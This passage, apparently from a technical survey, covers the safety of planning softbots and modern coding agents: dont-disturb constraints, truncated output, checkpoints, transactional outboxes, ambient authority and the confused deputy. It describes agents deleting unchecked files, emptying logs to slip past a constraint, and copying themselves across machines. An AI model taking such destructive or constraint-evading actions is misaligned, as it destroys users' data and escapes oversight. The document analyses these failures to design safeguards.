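Even a short expiry time leaves a gap between checking and acting, in which another program can add a file. In computer security, this is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking again shortens the gap but cannot eliminate it.

A safer method is to limit what the final command can do. The softbot can delete only the files it has checked, by name, and then run `rmdir`, which fails if the directory still contains a file with another name. This doesn't protect a checked file that someone edits or replaces after the check. To reduce that risk, the softbot could first move the directory to a private location, check it there, and delete it later. Programs that look for the old path would no longer find the directory, but a program that already had one of its files open could still write to that file.

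Weld and Etzioni's safety rules do not solve this problem. Their rule against deleting files without a tape backup assumes that the agent starts with complete and correct information and is the only cause of change. They ended their list of open questions by asking how to weaken these assumptions. Babaian and Schmolze's method can describe gaps in the agent's information more precisely, but it still assumes that everything the agent has recorded is correct and that only the agent changes the world.

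### Partial and outdated information in coding agents

Before choosing each command, a coding agent without a table of recorded facts has to work out from its instructions and earlier output what is still unknown.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning. It gives a language model a set of facts, a rule and a statement, and asks whether the statement is true, false or unknown. Each scenario has three versions, with the same facts but different instructions about missing information. A statement that the model can neither find nor derive is unknown in the open-world version and false in the closed-world version. In the local version, it is false if it belongs to a category that the prompt lists as complete, and unknown otherwise.

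The softbot needed this distinction in `/tex`, but the test makes part of the task easier because the prompt tells the model which rule to use and which categories are complete. A shell doesn't provide this information, so an agent has to recognise that `ls -a` gives a complete list of one directory, that plain `ls` does not, and that neither covers the contents of subdirectories. A model could therefore do well on *ClosureBench* and still misjudge what a command's output covers.

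Harnesses often shorten long output because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose a directory contains 5,000 files and the harness passes on only the first 200 names. If those 200 files all have backups and the agent concludes that the whole directory is safe to delete, it has repeated the mistake with the three records in `/tex`. The agent can use a shortened list to find a file without a backup, but not to confirm that every file has one.

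The harness should therefore tell the model when it has removed part of the output. The agent can also leave the full comparison to another program, such as `diff -rq /tex /backup/tex`, which reports only the differences between the two directory trees. Even if the harness shortens this report, one missing or changed file is enough to stop the deletion. The agent should trust an empty report only if the exit status confirms that the comparison succeeded, because a failed command can also leave it with no output.

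In long sessions, some harnesses replace earlier messages with a summary to make room for new ones, and the summary can lose similar details. An agent might check the files in `/tex`, later move `draft.tex` there, and then receive a summary that reads "all files in `/tex` have backups". That was true when the agent checked, but the summary omits both the time of the check and the later move. XII would have detected the move as a threat if a later step still depended on the check. The coding agent has to notice the conflict itself, and it may no longer have the information it needs after the summary. A separate log of the original command, its time and any later changes would help, but checking again before a deletion is usually simpler.

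Agents can also guess which environment a resource belongs to. Software teams often keep a test environment, where mistakes do little harm, apart from the production environment that customers use. Suppose an agent working on test software finds an unlabeled database called `app-data`. Under the closed-world assumption, it may treat the missing production label as evidence that the database belongs to the test environment.

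To find out who uses the database, the agent would have to query the service that hosts it, check which programs connect to it, or ask the user. Running `ls` again would not settle the question, because a configuration file's name and location may not show who uses the database. If the agent still doesn't know, it should not delete the database merely because it has inferred that the database is for testing.

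## Acting before the plan is complete

A planner that lacks facts it needs must either plan around the gaps or run commands to fill them. Etzioni and colleagues considered three ways for Rodney to do this.

One approach was to plan for every contingency. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) gives the example of a skier who doesn't know which roads are open. The skier plans to check the road to one resort, continue if it is clear, and otherwise go to a different resort. Every further uncertainty adds branches, so the planner may ignore unlikely ones as long as the whole plan succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. This is acceptable when failure means a lost day of skiing, but ε limits only how often a plan fails, not how much damage a failure does. If ε is 0.01, a plan with a 1 percent chance of finding no file and a plan with a 1 percent chance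 of deleting a thesis both pass.

A more basic problem with contingency plans for Rodney was that the planner must know the possible outcomes in advance. Etzioni and colleagues ask readers to imagine logging in to an unfamiliar machine and trying to write the right series of `cd` and `ls` commands before seeing any of its directories.

Rodney could also make an assumption and replan if it proved false. It is reasonable to assume that a file is readable, because if it isn't, `wc` returns an error and the user loses nothing. But if the user has asked where a file is, the softbot can't assume an answer.

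The group therefore chose to gather facts while planning. Rodney could run `ls` halfway through, see which files existed, and plan the rest. But a planner that can run commands before its plan is complete can also delete files with `rm` at that stage.

### Rodney's loop

Etzioni and colleagues print the algorithm as pseudocode. Rodney repeats these steps:

1. Decide whether to run a step that is already in the plan. A separate function makes this choice.
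2. If a step runs and fails, backtrack. If it succeeds, record its effects, remove it from the plan and mark the condition it supplied as true in the current state. If the command revealed new objects, such as files in a listing, set up a choice among them.
3. If no step runs, pick an unmet goal, list the ways to achieve it and try one. Deal with any threats.
4. If the goal has no options left, or a threat has no solution, return to the latest choice with an untried alternative.

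The loop succeeds when the goals hold on the real machine, and fails when Rodney runs out of alternatives.

Rodney added each command it ran to its stack of earlier choices. The pseudocode has no step for undoing a command, so backtracking past an `rm` leaves the file deleted.

Suppose a user tells Rodney to delete `run1.dat`, a large file of measurements, and to print `report.ps`. The report doesn't exist yet, and a program called `plot` must first create it from `run1.dat`. The run could go like this:

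| What Rodney does | State of the plan | `run1.dat` |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the deletion first and adds `rm run1.dat` | One step, ready to run | On the disk |
| Runs `rm` | Deletion goal met | Gone |
| Adds `lpr report.ps`, runs `ls` and finds no such file | Printing needs a report | Gone |
| Tries `plot`, which needs `run1.dat` | No way to supply the data | Gone |
| Backtracks past `rm` and finds no alternative | Failed | Gone |

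Every command worked, but the user has neither the data nor the report. If Rodney had planned both jobs before running `rm`, it would have detected that the deletion threatened the data `plot` needed, and put `plot` before `rm`.

XII was more cautious. It ran a step only when it could plan no further, according to *Interleaving Planning and Execution* (Pryor and Collins, 1996). This would help here if the planner could work out that it needed `plot` without looking at the disk. But if it was waiting for the result of `ls`, both `ls` and `rm` might be ready to run, and choosing `rm` would still lose the data. The operators already labeled `observe` effects, so a simple precaution would be to run all the steps that have only those effects first.

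### When a solution disappears

In the `run1.dat` example, running `rm` left no possible plan for an order that could have been carried out when the user gave it. Golden and colleagues concluded that completeness, the guarantee of finding a plan if one exists, is "ill-defined" for a planner that also executes actions, because an irreversible action such as `rm` can make a solvable goal unsolvable.

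Golden and colleagues illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. One choice wins and the other kills him, and he can't find out what is behind either door without opening it. Opening the correct door is a winning plan, so by the formal definition a complete planner would have to produce a plan guaranteed to win, which is impossible with the information available. They hoped to find a better definition later.

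Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso later built a planner with a weaker guarantee. It always stops, either because it has reached the goal or because no plan can reach the goal any longer. This rules out endless searching, but a softbot that deleted `run1.dat` and then stopped because the goal had become unreachable would still meet the guarantee.

### Leap before you look

Sometimes acting is the only practical way to find something out. Golden gives the example of checking whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15. The obvious method is to dial it, but many planners required an agent to know in advance that an action would have the desired effect. Under that rule, the agent would need to know the combination before dialing it. A softbot looking for a file has the same problem, because `ls /papers` reveals the location of `aips.tex` only if the file is in `/papers`.

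When PUCCINI ran a command on the assumption that a condition held, it recorded its commitment to check the condition as a verification link. The link has four parts: the action that relies on the condition, the condition itself, the effect that will reveal whether it held, and the action that has this effect. An ordinary link for an observation requires the softbot to check the condition before acting, but a verification link has it check afterward.

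Three rules keep the reasoning sound:

- The check must be an observation, for the same reason as with an `initially` goal.
- No step may change the condition between the command and the check.
- Any step whose own preconditions depend on the unconfirmed result must wait for the check.

Printing shows why this is useful. The `lpr` command sends a file to the printer but returns no information about the print job, so the softbot has to run `lpq`, which lists the queue, to find out whether the job exists. Golden writes that this problem had stumped the softbot team from the beginning. With a verification link, PUCCINI could run `lpr` and confirm the result with `lpq`. Some commands provide their own check. For example, the output of `finger map` shows whether there is a user with the login name `map`.

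Golden tested PUCCINI on ten typical softbot requests, including finding web pages and printing files. PUCCINI completed all ten with verification links, eight when only a command's own output could verify that command, and two with no verification links. Golden warns that the last result is not entirely fair, because the group had written the operators for `ls` and `finger` to rely on these links. The first two versions examined the same number of plans for the eight requests they both completed, so the extra flexibility did not enlarge the search. Golden did not measure what damage a wrong assumption might cause.

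Soundness here means that PUCCINI treats a goal as achieved only once it has evidence, but this doesn't limit what happens when an assumption is false. Golden notes that trying every combination of the safe would be a bad idea if it had an alarm.

Guessing where a file is and checking with `ls` wastes at most a few listings, but doing the same with `rm` can delete other files. Suppose a user wants to delete a core dump that could be in any of 12 directories. On Linux, `rm -v /logs/*` deletes the ordinary files in `/logs` and prints their names. A softbot could assume that the core dump was there, run the command, and read the output to see whether it was right. If not, it would try the next directory. The softbot would follow all three rules and correctly report success, even though it might have deleted the ordinary files in all 12 directories.

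A softbot should therefore act first only when a wrong assumption does little harm or is easy to reverse. As with the choice of Mitchell, this means weighing the likely harm against the effort of checking first. PUCCINI's published algorithm does not make this comparison. In a 2003 course review, Shaked complained that the paper offered no rules of thumb for when to run part of a plan and when to keep planning.

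### Measuring premature action

Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini, in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning* (1992), measured how often a planner acts too soon. Their robot had to bolt three toolboxes shut. Each bolt needed a wrench of the right size, the wrenches could be in any of the boxes, and the robot could use a sensor to measure a bolt. The typical mistake was to bolt a box shut and then discover that it held a wrench needed for another box.

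Under a strategy called Stop and Execute, the planner started acting as soon as it reached a goal that depended on a sensor reading. The results in the table are averages over different orders of working on the boxes. The last column is from a separate experiment in which the robot could unbolt a box and try again.

| Bolt sizes unknown | Plans without premature action | Actions needed if the robot can undo |
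|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 23.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 27.2 |
| 3 | 37% | 30.8 |

The alternative, Continue Elsewhere, was to plan as much as possible before acting. It did better with one unknown size, but with three unknown sizes it succeeded in only 22 percent of cases. Planning further ahead helped little when most of the extra plan rested on arbitrary choices. Gathering information early helped more. When one size was unknown, dealing with that box first raised success under Stop and Execute to 100 percent.

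Krebsbach and colleagues also found that guessing could be better than using a perfect sensor. The best success rate was 37 percent with three unknown sizes and 67 percent with two. If the robot guessed one size and was right with probability *r*, its chance of success was therefore 0.67 × *r*, which is higher than 0.37 once *r* exceeds about 0.55. The robot could also need to take actions to get into position to use the sensor, and those actions could be premature.

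This is poor advice for deleting files. The softbot can usually run `ls` without having to change anything, so checking is usually safe and takes little effort. The calculation also treats a wrong guess like any other failed plan, but wrongly deleting a file can destroy data.

Early action is easier to justify when there is a deadline. In *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution*, Elboher, Shperberg and Shimony (2021) weigh the extra search time gained by acting early against the greater risk of choosing the wrong action. In *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues study cases in which an agent will miss its goal unless it acts before its plan is complete. A softbot clearing a disk usually has time to keep planning.

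### One command at a time

A coding agent that runs one command at a time resembles Rodney with its execution function always set to "run". The model's reasoning may extend several steps ahead and include the fact that `plot` needs `run1.dat`. If it doesn't, the harness can't detect the threat because it has no stored plan to check.

Some coding agents offer a plan-first mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. This fits the toolbox results, since the agent gathers information before it does anything hard to reverse. But the plan is in English and may be too vague to check. A line such as "remove obsolete data files" doesn't tell the user that `run1.dat` is one of them. The agent may also depart from the plan when a command fails, and some facts, such as whether a database upgrade works, emerge only during execution. Having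 an approved plan also doesn't make the agent's changes reversible.

### Undo and checkpoints

Another approach is to let the agent act but ensure that its mistakes can be undone. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their design depended on undoing actions. A system can keep earlier versions of files and databases, and it can save a copy of an e-mail before deleting it. To limit the storage this takes, Patil and colleagues suggested grouping actions and saving the state at set points. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending e-mail, they proposed limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read e-mail but not send it.

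Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state in which it is taken. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the previous state. By this test, `mv a b` is reversible if `b` doesn't exist, but not if it overwrites the only copy of `b`, so a list of "safe" commands can't classify `mv` correctly in every case.

A harness may save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point. If it rewinds only the conversation, the agent loses its record of commands whose effects remain, as in Rodney's backtracking. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that checkpoints of the system's state, saved after each turn that changed files or processes, restored local state where rewinding the conversation had failed. If the harness restores only the files, the agent may rely on changes that no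 longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the conversation and files together and keeps a separate memory of failed attempts, so that the agent has a reason not to repeat them.

A checkpoint can also cover too little or too much. If it saves only the files changed with the harness's editing tool, it will miss a file the agent deletes with `rm`. If it restores a whole directory, it may erase work the user has done since. *ACRFence* (2026) lists several problems for Cursor, including an undo that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

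Restoring a local checkpoint cannot recall an e-mail or restore a database on someone else's server, and it may cause an agent to repeat an external action. For example, if the program crashes after an agent makes a payment and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *ACRFence* reports that none of 12 major agent frameworks ensured that such an action happened exactly once. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if evidence shows that the first attempt did not run, if running the action twice has the same effect as running it once, or if something removes duplicates. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the systems it covers, and finds the reversal of external effects rarer still.

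### Holding actions back until the end

Databases offer a different model, the transaction, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this to coding agents and other agents that use tools. Their system works in three stages:

1. The agent changes a shadow copy of the local files. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox, and Cordon does not send them yet.
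2. Cordon checks the whole task, including which earlier results influenced each pending action.
3. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved external actions. Otherwise, it discards the changes and blocks the outbox.

Checking the whole task before running any commands can reveal problems that are hard to see in any one command. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step seems reasonable, but the message may expose the key. In the `run1.dat` example, this check would let the agent discover that it needed the data while the original file still existed.

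Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the harmful change took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the comparison checks themselves, and the tests focused on dangers spread over several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often Cordon would miss a problem in ordinary use.

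The approach works only while actions are still waiting. Once Cordon sends an e-mail or deletes a remote database, it can't roll the action back, though it can keep a record to help people repair the damage. Some tasks also can't hold every action for a final check. If an agent had to ask a colleague which database to delete, the harness would have to release that question early and keep the deletion in the outbox until the answer arrived.

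## Testing for harm inside the planner

A check before an irreversible action needs a way to tell which actions are harmful. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni proposed building this test into the planner. Users would list conditions that the agent must never make false, called dont-disturb constraints, and the planner would test each action against them before adding it to a plan. If the agent finishes planning before it acts, it can reject a harmful action while the user's files are still intact.

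Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms." They wanted to show what a definition of harm might look like and how a planner could check it quickly, and they did not claim to have found the right one. They credit research on goal conflicts by Wilensky and by Luria with a precursor of the idea. Luria's 1988 dissertation came from Berkeley, where the UNIX Consultant was developed.

### Utility functions, proofs and reactive agents

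The usual approach at the time was a utility function, which ranks possible outcomes by how desirable they are. An agent with a good utility function would rank a full disk above a disk with the thesis missing. It could also make trade-offs, such as losing an old log to let an urgent job finish. But the agent then has to find the best plan instead of stopping at the first one that works, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni instead accepted any plan that achieves the goal and obeys the constraints, although they acknowledged that constraints can express less than a utility function.

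They also considered temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times. The agent would have to prove that each action was harmless before taking it. They found this elegant, but the proofs could take an impractical amount of computation. Some existing planners, including ZENO, which Weld had helped to write, accepted goals about periods of time, but they seemed too slow for a softbot.

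Another possibility was an agent that reacts to its surroundings without planning, with each reaction designed to be safe. The designers would have to redesign the reactions for every goal a general-purpose agent might receive, and again for every user with a different idea of harm. With constraints, each user can supply a different list without changing the planner.

### What a dont-disturb constraint forbids

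Weld and Etzioni give this constraint to stop an agent from deleting files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the constraint requires every file *f* to have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. Deleting a file that has no tape copy would violate the constraint.

The formal definition compares the machine before the plan with the machine after each action. Let *w*₀ be a logical description of the machine at the start, and *w*ⱼ the description after the *j*-th of *n* actions. Let *C* be the condition to protect and θ a way of filling in its blanks, such as choosing `paper.tex` for *f*. The actions satisfy dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every θ and every *j* from 1 to *n*:

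if *w*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *w*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

⊨ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. So if the condition holds for a file at the start, it must still hold after every action. If it does not hold at the start, the agent does not have to make it true.

| The file at the start | Is the condition true? | What the agent must not do |
|---|---|---|
| On disk and on tape | Yes | Destroy both copies |
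| On disk only | Yes | Delete the file before archiving it |
| On tape only | Yes | Erase the tape copy before restoring the file to disk |
| Neither | No | Nothing is forbidden |

The constraint in the last row lets the agent create a temporary file and delete it afterwards. It also lets the agent run a program for six hours and then delete the results, as long as both steps belong to the same plan. Each new order sets a new starting point, so the constraint protects any results that still exist when the user gives the next order.

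Weld and Etzioni use an example to show that the agent only has to avoid new violations of a rule. Their rule is that nobody else may read the files of a user called Gore. If Gore's `.plan` file is already readable, the agent can leave it that way, but it must not make any of Gore's other files readable.

This limit also prevents constraints from contradicting one another. An agent that does nothing obeys every dont-disturb constraint, so any set of them is consistent. If constraints were orders to make conditions true, two of them could conflict, and no general procedure can determine whether a set of such orders is consistent. Weld and Etzioni even allow the condition "*P* and not *P*", which they interpret as an order to leave *P* unchanged. For this to work, the planner must apply the definition to each half separately, because the whole condition can never be true.

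A `dont-disturb` constraint applies to every request and overrides the user's orders, unlike Rodney's `hands-off` constraint, which belonged to one request. For tidiness, a weaker constraint called `restore` requires the agent to return a condition to its original state by the end of the plan. The planner adds these cleanup goals once it has a safe plan, and abandons any it cannot achieve.

### The violation test

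Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. A function called `violation` returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*" and the effect makes *P* false, the function returns "not *Q*", because the action does harm only if *Q* is false too. It returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never does.

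Unless the answer is "false", the planner must use one of four responses:

- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the planner may add the action. This covers deleting a temporary file, since the file did not exist at the start.
- **Confront:** if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, the planner adds a goal to make that condition false when the action runs. For example, `mv a b` destroys a file only if one called `b` exists, so the planner can rename the old `b` first.
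- **Evade:** the planner lets the effect happen but makes it harmless. It can put a copy of `paper.tex` on tape before running `rm paper.tex`.
- **Refuse:** the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach its goal.

The agent can refuse one action and still carry out the user's order another way. It refuses the order only when no safe way is left.

A plan may leave the order of some steps open, and it counts as safe only if every order it permits is safe. A plan that archives `paper.tex` and deletes it, without specifying which happens first, would fail. When the planner uses evasion, it makes the tape copy a precondition of `rm`, so it must archive the file first.

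Because the test uses effects rather than command names, one constraint can cover `rm`, `mv` and any other command whose operator lists deletion as an effect. Many permission rules for today's coding agents match the text of a command instead.

The test takes little computation. Its running time is proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of literals in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint. A literal is a single statement, such as "`paper.tex` is not a file". Testing `rm`, which has one effect, against the two-part backup constraint takes about two comparisons. Testing a command with five effects against a set of constraints with 40 literals would take about 200. *c* is counted after the constraint is rewritten in a standard logical form, which can make a complicated constraint much longer.

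The responses add some work for the planner. Refusing takes constant time, while disavowing may require a search of the whole description of the starting state. Confronting and evading can add new goals, which then need plans.

None of this limits the total time. Refusals may speed up the search by removing options, but Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan and might never stop. A user could then wait indefinitely for an answer to an order the agent should have refused.

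The planner may also miss a safe plan if it tests an action too early. For instance, if it tests a deletion before choosing which file to delete, it may reject the deletion even though deleting some files would be harmless. Weld and Etzioni accepted this flaw because they believed that a test without it would take exponential time in the worst case.

### A disk that is 94 percent full

The disk-use order shows how the backup constraint works in practice. Suppose a 1,000 MB disk has 940 MB in use, and the user orders the agent to get below 900 MB. The agent can alter only three items:

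- a 25 MB core dump, which is on tape;
- 30 MB of papers, which are not on tape and do not compress any further;
- a 20 MB log, which is not on tape and compresses to 5 MB.

These numbers are invented. The 1994 formalism had no arithmetic, so a real softbot would have needed another way to add up the file sizes.

| Plan | Space in use afterwards | Below 900 MB? | Obeys the constraint? |
|---|---:|---|---|
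| Delete the dump | 915 MB | No | Yes |
| Delete the dump and compress the log | 900 MB | No | Yes |
| Delete the dump and the log | 895 MB | Yes | No |
| Delete the dump and the papers | 885 MB | Yes | No |
| Archive the log, then delete the dump and the log | 895 MB | Yes | Yes |
| Archive the papers, then delete the dump and the papers | 885 MB | Yes | Yes |

The planner might proceed as follows:

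1. It considers deleting the dump. The test returns "the dump is not on tape". This is false, so the planner can evade without adding a step. The disk would go down to 915 MB.
2. It considers compressing the log. The log would still exist, so there is no conflict. This saves 15 MB and reaches exactly 900 MB, which is not below 900.
3. It considers deleting the log instead. The test returns "the log is not on tape", which is true. The planner can't disavow the deletion, because the log existed at the start, and it can't confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally.
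4. It evades by archiving the log before deleting it. The disk would go down to 895 MB.

If the tape has only 15 MB free, neither the papers nor the original log will fit. The agent can still compress the log, archive the 5 MB version and delete it from the disk. If the tape has less than 5 MB free, or there is no tape drive, the agent has to refuse.

The user might rather lose the log than keep a full disk. The constraint treats the log and the papers alike, so the agent refuses anyway. A utility function could weigh the two losses differently. Weld and Etzioni left open whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the expensive methods they had rejected.

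### Losses that the constraint allows

The agent has an easier way to obey both the order and the constraint. On Linux, `truncate -s 0 log` empties the log but leaves a file with that name, so its condition remains true. Deleting the dump and emptying the log would bring the disk down to 895 MB in two commands, without a tape. A planner that prefers short plans would choose this over archiving. It could empty the papers in the same way.

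To prevent this, the user could protect each file's contents as well as its existence. But the agent could not then correct a spelling mistake in a paper or add a line to a log without first copying the file to tape.

An out-of-date backup also satisfies `written.to.tape`. A better condition would be that the current version is on tape. Every command that edits a file would then need an effect that makes this condition false.

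Testing for harm inside the planner adds work for whoever writes the operators. The planner tests only listed effects, so a description of `mv` that omits overwriting passes the test. Weld and Etzioni also excluded general rules that derive one fact from another, so each operator must list every condition that the command changes. They called this "unpalatable", but it was standard practice in planning. A new constraint on confidential files might require adding effects to `chmod`, the mail command, the print command and anything else that can reveal a file. With 40 operators and ten protected conditions, the writer has 400 combinations to consider, which could take a long time even though the test itself runs quickly.

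#### A gap in disavowal

As worded, the disavow response would also allow some harmful plans. Suppose the agent is told to get the same disk below 870 MB. Deleting the dump and papers and compressing the log reaches exactly 870 MB, so the agent has to remove all three items to comply. The dump's copy is on a separate tape, and the agent has one blank tape that holds 30 MB.

The papers and the log do not fit on that tape together, even with the log compressed. The planner could propose these steps:

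1. Archive the log and delete it from the disk.
2. Overwrite the tape with the papers, then delete the papers.
3. Delete the dump, which brings the disk down to 865 MB.

Overwriting the tape destroys the last copy of the log. The planner may disavow the relevant effect, "the log is not on tape", because it was already true at the start. Yet the plan violates the formal definition, because the log existed at the start and by the end is on neither the disk nor the tape. The causal link doesn't prevent this, because it protects the tape copy only until `rm` has run.

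A safer rule would compare the whole condition with the starting state, so the planner could disavow the effect only if the log was missing from both disk and tape at the start. In this example, the planner would have to reject the overwriting and refuse the order.

#### Choosing what to protect

Someone also has to write the list of constraints. The backup rule protects rows in a database or messages on a mail server only if the designer describes them as files. A ban on all deletions would be simpler to write, but it would also protect the unneeded dump, as the similar `hands-off` constraint would.

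### Files missing from the records

Weld and Etzioni made assumptions that a Unix softbot could not rely on: the agent has complete information, only the agent changes the world, and each action happens as one indivisible step with predictable effects.

Missing information is especially dangerous because the definition protects a file only if the starting description implies that the file is on disk or on tape. Suppose the records for the directory `/tex` omit `thesis.tex`. Under the closed-world assumption, the thesis counts as being on neither disk nor tape, so the agent has nothing to protect. Under the open-world assumption, its status is unknown, so the starting description still doesn't imply that it is on either. Applied literally, the definition allows `rm -r /tex` in both cases.

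A cautious agent would have to establish that every file in a directory had a copy on tape before deleting the directory. With XII's local closed-world knowledge (LCW), it could confirm that it had checked all the files. A standing constraint could require the backup check for all deletions, so that users would not have to include it in each order. Papers on XII and dont-disturb were due to appear at the same 1994 conference, so the group had most of what it needed to build such a check.

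The violation test runs during planning, so it uses the expected result of the archive command. But a tape drive may stop halfway through the archive, or another user may overwrite the tape before the agent runs `rm`. To catch either problem, the softbot would need to read the tape and compare it with the original just before the deletion.

### Whether later softbots used the test

In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld had not implemented their safety ideas and wrote that the subject needed much more investigation. There is no clear evidence that any later Washington softbot ran the violation test. In *The XII Planner*, Weld, Golden and Etzioni describe XII as fully implemented and based on UCPOP, an earlier planner from the group. Their summary of its improvements covers execution and missing information but not harm. In 1995, Etzioni and Weld still listed softbot safety systems among the field's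 challenges.

The idea did reach a widely shared planning language. In *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out a notation for a planning competition, and Weld was on the committee that produced it. They based their manual on one for UCPOP's language and included an optional feature for safety constraints. Their example is again a softbot that must not delete files that have no tape copy. The option named after UCPOP includes this feature, which suggests that UCPOP's language had something similar, but it isn't evidence that a softbot ever used it.

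The PDDL version, by Ghallab and colleagues, is also weaker because it allows a plan to break a safety constraint partway through if the condition is true again by the end. An agent could make a confidential memo readable for an hour and then protect it again, but other people might have copied it in the meantime. The 1994 definition forbids this because the condition must hold after every action.

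Few planners seem to have adopted the feature. In *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, an online guide to the language, Green and Dolejsi rate support for safety constraints as "Poor/None" and their use as "Rare/None". They add that it is not really clear how a safety constraint differs from a goal. The two differ when a violation exists before the plan begins. If `.plan` is already readable, a goal that all of a user's files be private would require the agent to protect it, while a safety constraint would let the agent leave it alone.

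## Acting with the user's full authority

Weld and Etzioni's rules against harm would have worked only inside the softbot's planner. If the planner missed a harmful effect, only the operating system could still block the action. Unix decides whether to allow an action mainly by whose account it comes from, and a softbot ran in its user's account.

### What a process inherits

Unix runs each program as a process with a user's identity. A process normally passes this identity to any process it starts, so the commands a softbot issued ran as if the user had typed them. The softbot therefore had ambient authority, which is permission that a program holds only because of who runs it and that applies to every command it issues.

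Even a simple job such as printing `report.ps` gave the softbot far more authority than it needed:

| Resource | What the print job needs | What the user's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read `report.ps` | Read, change or delete any of the user's files |
| Printers | Send one job and check its status | Send any number of jobs to any printer open to the user |
| Mail | No access | Send mail to anyone in the user's name |
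| Other machines | No access, if the printer is local | Log in wherever the account has access |

Marking a file read-only does little to stop such a program. The owner of a file can change its permissions with `chmod`, and so can any process that runs as the owner. The `rm` command doesn't need permission to write to the file, only to the directory that contains it. A `hands-off` constraint was meant to keep the planner from harming a file, but Unix would still have allowed the planner to delete it if a faulty operator had led it to do so.

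In one of Etzioni and colleagues' examples, Rodney mails the user when a colleague called Neal logs in to a machine called `june`. With the same authority to send mail, Rodney could email a private document to someone else.

They wrote that a softbot could log in to other machines and copy itself, which would have extended this authority further. Each copy would have the authority of the account it ran under, and stopping the original would not necessarily stop the copies.

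### The compiler and the billing file

A program can also hold authority from more than one source and use the wrong one. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how this destroyed data at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It goes like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine to run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output.
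2. The company wanted to know which language features people used, so it had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information.
5. A user gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

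The compiler needed the authority of the user who ran it to write the debugging output, and the authority of its license to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. The user had no right to write to BILL, but got the compiler to do so. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Hardy does not blame the compiler's code, which was correct until Tymshare added the license. A check inside the compiler would not have worked well. If it rejected every file in SYSX, it would block users who had a right to write there. If it rejected only BILL, someone would have to update it whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory.

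An access control list, which records who may use a file, has a similar weakness. Tymshare could have protected the billing information by replacing the license with a separate list for each file and leaving the compiler off the list for BILL. But the compiler had to be on the list for STAT, so a user could still have named STAT and overwritten the statistics. The list doesn't specify that the compiler may write to STAT only to record statistics.

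Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the system had kinds of authority besides access to files. The rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred capabilities. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first for statistics and the second for debugging. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

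Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control lists and capabilities are fundamentally different kinds of system, though they may seem to be two ways of recording the same permissions.

A Unix file descriptor, a number that refers to a file a process has already opened, is similar to a capability. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, suggest having a small launcher program open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler cannot access another file by guessing a number. But an ordinary Unix process can also open files by name, so the compiler's account must not have permission to write to BILL.

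Capabilities let a program use the right authority, but don't ensure that it will. A compiler with a bug could still write debugging output through its capability for STAT. A programmer can find and fix that bug, but a language model chooses which authority to use again in every run, and the text it has just read can influence that choice.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission.

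The paper also advises designers to start with no access and add permissions as needed. If they forget one, the system refuses a legitimate request and someone soon notices. If they start with full access and forget a prohibition, nobody may notice until something goes wrong. Rodney's `hands-off` constraints worked the second way, so the planner could change anything the user had not thought to protect.

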